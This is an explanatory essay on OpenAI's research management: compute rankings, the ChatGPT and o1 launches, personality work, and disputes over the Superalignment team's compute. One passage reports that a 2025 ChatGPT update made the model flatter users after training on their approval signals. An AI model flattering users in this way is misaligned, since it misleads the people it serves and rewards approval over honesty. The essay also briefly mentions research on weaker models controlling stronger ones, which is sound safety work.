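Chen and Pachocki now apply the leadership's opinions through a regular ranking of projects. Every month or two, they rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, for a research staff of around 500. The ranking helps decide who gets compute, and Chen says people are very creative about making backroom deals for more. Pachocki reserves a large block of compute for the methods that scale best, even when spreading it around would speed up many smaller projects. He judges a method by criteria that would have been familiar to Sutskever and Amodei: whether the lab understands it, whether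 it will scale, and whether later work can build on it.

Just after Google released Gemini 3, Chen told Core Memory that exploration gets more compute than training the finished models, and that OpenAI's job was not to chase other labs' benchmark results. That same December, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times and based on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee described feeling like a "second-class citizen". Chen disputed this, saying that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute, with hundreds of bottom-up projects.

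Both sides may be describing the same budget. A lab can use most of its compute for exploration and still devote nearly all of that exploration to language models, and Chen did not say how much compute went to anything else. The complaint that grants were too small to test an idea is more worrying, because DALL-E took a long time to produce a recognizable picture.

Tworek left in January 2026 after a disagreement over continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership turned down his requests for staff and compute to work on it, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek said he was leaving to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". In the summary of his interview, he blames the race to have the best model every quarter and team boundaries that limit what each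 group may study. Pachocki has since said that OpenAI is working towards continual learning, but by improving a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. He thinks the existing models can achieve continual learning, and Tworek doubts it. Tworek had been one of the dreamers whose minority view led to o1, which is a reason to take his doubts seriously, though that success doesn't make his new idea right.

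Later in 2026 OpenAI stopped offering video generation. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the video model Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that the company lacked the compute to pursue both. It did not have enough even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting so heavily on text models, Brockman said "absolutely, yes", but argued that a lab has to choose. Sora's researchers would continue their work for use in robotics. Image generation stayed in ChatGPT because it was popular and, unlike Sora, ran on the GPT architecture.

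## Research and product: the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI kept image generation in 2026 partly because people liked it. That reason would not have applied at the lab McGrew joined, which had no customers and planned to reach AGI by writing papers. He describes the company's change as a series of refoundings. By his count, one came every 18 months to two years, and each changed the company's purpose and what its staff thought their job was.

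### Four refoundings

McGrew told Redpoint that writing papers never felt like the right path to him, Altman or Brockman, who had all come from start-ups. The first refounding turned the nonprofit into a company that could take investors' money, because it needed more money than it had. The change was controversial inside the lab. In Wallstreetcn's translation, it was controversial partly because OpenAI would sooner or later have to deal with products. TubeGraph's notes mention only the need to raise money.

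The second was the partnership with Microsoft, which upset people more. McGrew says some colleagues could accept making money but thought it terrible to give the proceeds to a big technology company. The third was the API, which lets outside developers pay to use a model in their own software. He says Microsoft might not have seen the value of the models, so OpenAI had to show that people wanted them. The fourth was ChatGPT. After GPT-3, McGrew and his colleagues had come to believe that people would eventually talk to a model directly, rather than through a developer's software. He reports no comparable quarrel over the API or ChatGPT.

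The interval McGrew gives is accurate only as an average. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, took Microsoft's first investment that July, opened the API in June 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. These four changes came in the seven years after its founding, an average of one every 21 months, but the first three came within 15 months. People who had joined to write papers had very little time to get used to a new purpose before it changed again.

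Brockman doesn't think OpenAI's purpose changed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that starting as a nonprofit, which Altman proposed, made perfect sense, and that the company has since changed its structure around an "invariant" mission. McGrew may partly agree, depending on which record of his interview is right. In the translation, he says the founders would already have told you in 2017 that they wanted to build a model everyone could use, but didn't know how. In TubeGraph's version, they discovered that goal along the way. TubeGraph's version fits McGrew's word "refounding" better, since in the translation the refoundings changed only the method, which is close to Brockman's view.

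### The launch in November 2022

McGrew says OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, but had not released it, when it was considering ChatGPT, which ran on the older and weaker GPT-3.5. The lab wanted to release a chat model once its staff found it good enough to use every day. In November they looked at ChatGPT and decided it was not quite good enough. John Schulman, the co-founder leading the team, said he just wanted to release it and get some experience with outside users. McGrew remembers thinking that a thousand users would be a success. The lab decided against a waiting list, so anybody could try it.

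Brockman's account agrees on the main points. He says GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and that once the staff had used it, all the older models looked bad to them. OpenAI had to pay the roughly 200 people who tested ChatGPT before its release, so the testing gave little sign of demand. He saw the launch as a way to practice running a language model for the public, so that the company's systems would be ready for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

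Mark Chen and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, discussed the same weeks on an OpenAI podcast (2025). Chen recalled that Sutskever put ten hard questions to the model and found only about five of the answers acceptable, so OpenAI still had a real decision to make the night before the launch. Turley said there was always the question of whether two more weeks of training would give a better model. The host, Andrew Mayne, who was at OpenAI at the time, added that GPT-3.5 had been available for months and that its test scores had not changed. The new part was an interface that needed less careful prompting. This largely explains why so many researchers misjudged the launch, since they were judging the model, which was not new.

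Accounts differ on how deliberate the release was. McGrew says OpenAI intended to move to a consumer product and only the way it happened was accidental. But Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues had decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot and build tools for particular fields instead. They reversed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored" of ChatGPT. Turley has said on BG2Pod that it was free because OpenAI meant it as a demo and planned to wind it down after a month.

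OpenAI would not have planned to refound itself on a demo it expected to last a month. McGrew may well have believed since GPT-3 that people would talk to models directly, but in the autumn of 2022 the company was not acting on that belief with much conviction. ChatGPT became a refounding when the public took it up, and McGrew seems to be describing it in hindsight as more intentional than it was.

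His forecast of the audience was low even by OpenAI's standards. According to an account that Willison reproduces, some employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million people signed up within five days. Schulman, who had pushed for the release, told MIT Technology Review that he had expected a following but nothing like that level of popularity.

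### Research computers for a consumer product

Almost every system then broke. Brockman remembers the login page as a major bottleneck. Turley remembers running out of GPUs, the chips that run the models, and then out of database connections. The team put up a page with a poem of apology, which Turley thinks GPT-3 wrote, and this got them through the winter break.

McGrew says OpenAI temporarily moved some of its research computing to serve the new users. Neither Brockman nor Turley mentions this, but the shortage they describe makes it very plausible. Brockman adds that the lab's researchers had faster code for running the model than the public service was using. A group of people dropped other work to move that code to the service, he says, so research lost staff time as well as computing. McGrew doesn't say how much computing was moved or when the transfer ended, so it is impossible to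 tell how much research it delayed.

The lab also had trouble predicting how long it would have to go without those chips. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2022, had been hugely popular online and then faded from attention, and McGrew's colleagues feared that ChatGPT would do the same. Others remember similar doubts. Turley thought on the third day that ChatGPT was going viral but would "definitely" die off, and Mayne recalls Altman saying much the same at the Christmas party. McGrew says he was firmly convinced that it would last and would matter more than the API. Only his own account supports this, and he must have become convinced quickly, since he had been ready to settle for a thousand users.

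### Finding a use for o1-preview

Two years later, OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem with o1-preview. The model was plainly better at hard problems, but many people at the company asked whether anyone would find a use for it. McGrew told Redpoint that he thought the question was fair, because GPT-4 could already answer most of what people ask a chatbot, such as who the fourth Roman emperor was or how to heat up basmati rice.

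The lab's measurements were no help here, because a high score on difficult questions is little evidence of how often ordinary people have such questions. While developing o1, the researchers tracked GPQA, a set of questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. The model went from doing very poorly to answering nearly all of them, and by the time of the release McGrew no longer found the score interesting.

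McGrew's examples of good uses for o1 were programming and writing a policy brief, where the work is long and the parts have to fit together. He used o1 to teach his eight-year-old son to code. When the boy asked what a web crawler was, McGrew wanted a short program that showed how the web works and introduced few new ideas. A model that can check its work against each of these constraints has an advantage on such tasks. But McGrew admitted that most people who aren't programmers don't face them every day. He expected the larger benefit to come from agents that shop, book and get other things done over a long period, and said nobody had yet worked out what that product should look like.

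Brockman made a similar concession in 2026, when Stratechery asked him whether such a big consumer hit had used up GPUs and distracted the company from business customers. He said there was "some truth" to the view that OpenAI was late to agents. He also said that people who use a chatbot in place of a search engine may get little direct benefit from a more intelligent model. This supports the doubters of 2024, at least about the chat window. ChatGPT had shown that an old model could attract a huge number of users through a better interface. When o1-preview arrived in the same interface, most of those users had no immediate use for its abilities.

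### Personality and product people

McGrew thinks post-training needs a different kind of person. He told Sequoia Capital that intelligence is a "thin" problem because improvements in one area spread to others, as when work on mathematics makes a model better at legal reasoning. Personality, he said, is a "thick" problem because someone has to think through how the model should behave in many kinds of situations. He associates this work with Joanne Jang at OpenAI and Amanda Askell at Anthropic, whom he describes as "not research practitioners" but product managers or people who understand human nature very well.

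Chen illustrates such work with an example from OpenAI's long public document on how its models should behave. When a user holds a false belief, the model could simply reject it or work through the question with the user. OpenAI chose the second approach, which it could not have derived from a scaling law.

McGrew calls it a very hard research problem to give a model the personality someone has written down. The difficulty showed in 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, which a small fraction of heavy users noticed first. Chen explained that the company trains models partly on users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, and that people tend to approve of being praised. If that signal is weighted wrongly, training can make a model flatter users even though no product manager asked for it. McGrew therefore divides the labor a little too neatly, because the person who decides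 what the model should be like also needs to know what the training will reward.

### The disputes over safety

According to the account Willison reproduces, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. By the spring of 2024, senior safety researchers were leaving, and one said publicly that products had come first.

McGrew discusses none of this in the Redpoint, Y Combinator and Sequoia interviews. He does not mention Superalignment, the team OpenAI set up to control AI systems smarter than people, the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, or the resignation in May 2024 of Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever. The hosts never asked about these subjects, though some of their questions gave him a chance to raise them. When Redpoint's hosts asked which social effects of AI people should be discussing, he talked about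 human agency becoming scarce as intelligence became cheap. He also warned them that a robot arm in a family home could kill someone.

McGrew does not appear to have spoken publicly about these disputes elsewhere. He talked with Lonsdale in August 2023, the month after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Lonsdale's summary of the conversation lists the biases in ChatGPT's answers as a topic, but not the new team.

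OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike resigned ten months later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, and moved its work into the rest of the research organization (Goldman, 2024).

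The fullest account of the Superalignment team's compute is Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, which draws on half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's budget never came close to 20 percent and that the leadership routinely refused its flex requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

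The sources said that McGrew, as vice president of research, was the executive who told the team its requests had failed, and that others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Fortune. The report doesn't establish what he argued for before the decisions were made. His advice to managers deals at length with asking researchers to give up a cherished project, and it would be useful to know how he thought it applied here.

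OpenAI's exact promise is also uncertain. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarizing a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That would break the promise under either of the first two readings. It would be consistent with the third, but OpenAI dissolved the team before the first year ended.

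Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticized the company could lose their equity. Altman said that the company had never enforced this clause and was changing the paperwork. McGrew left four months later, so the old clause probably doesn't explain his reticence, though friendly hosts and ordinary loyalty might.

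OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the compute. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a response and wrote that OpenAI would have to do more on safety as its models became more consequential. They favored rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on controlling much later ones. This is a defensible research strategy, since a lab learns a good deal from systems it can test, but it does not answer Leike, because OpenAI had publicly promised the resources for the theoretical work.

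Kahn's reporting shows that the safety team lost an internal contest for GPUs, but not whether they went to ChatGPT or to other projects. Five of his sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. Brockman told Stratechery that the events of November 2023 grew out of personal tensions the company had failed to deal with, and that he saw no direct causal link to ChatGPT's success. He had quit in protest at Altman's dismissal, so he is hardly neutral, but Kahn's reporting doesn't contradict him.

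By August 2024, a report on the exodus of safety researchers (Fortune, 2024) had named eight more people who had left. One was Schulman, whose wish for experience with outside users had led to ChatGPT's release.

### Safety under a research executive

OpenAI reorganized its safety teams again in July 2026, under Chen. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the teams now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, is leaving, and Saachi Jain has temporarily taken over. Stan counts this as the second such reorganization in less than two years.

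McGrew's objection to separating researchers from engineers also supports the merger, because safety specialists who work beside the people training a model should find problems earlier than a separate department would. The danger is that one executive now has to both improve the models and say when they are not safe enough to release.

Superalignment's history suggests that the reporting line may matter less than the budget. The company's chief scientist co-led the team, but it could not get its flex requests approved. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute" behind OpenAI's new model, Astra, goes into safety and alignment, but he did not give a percentage.
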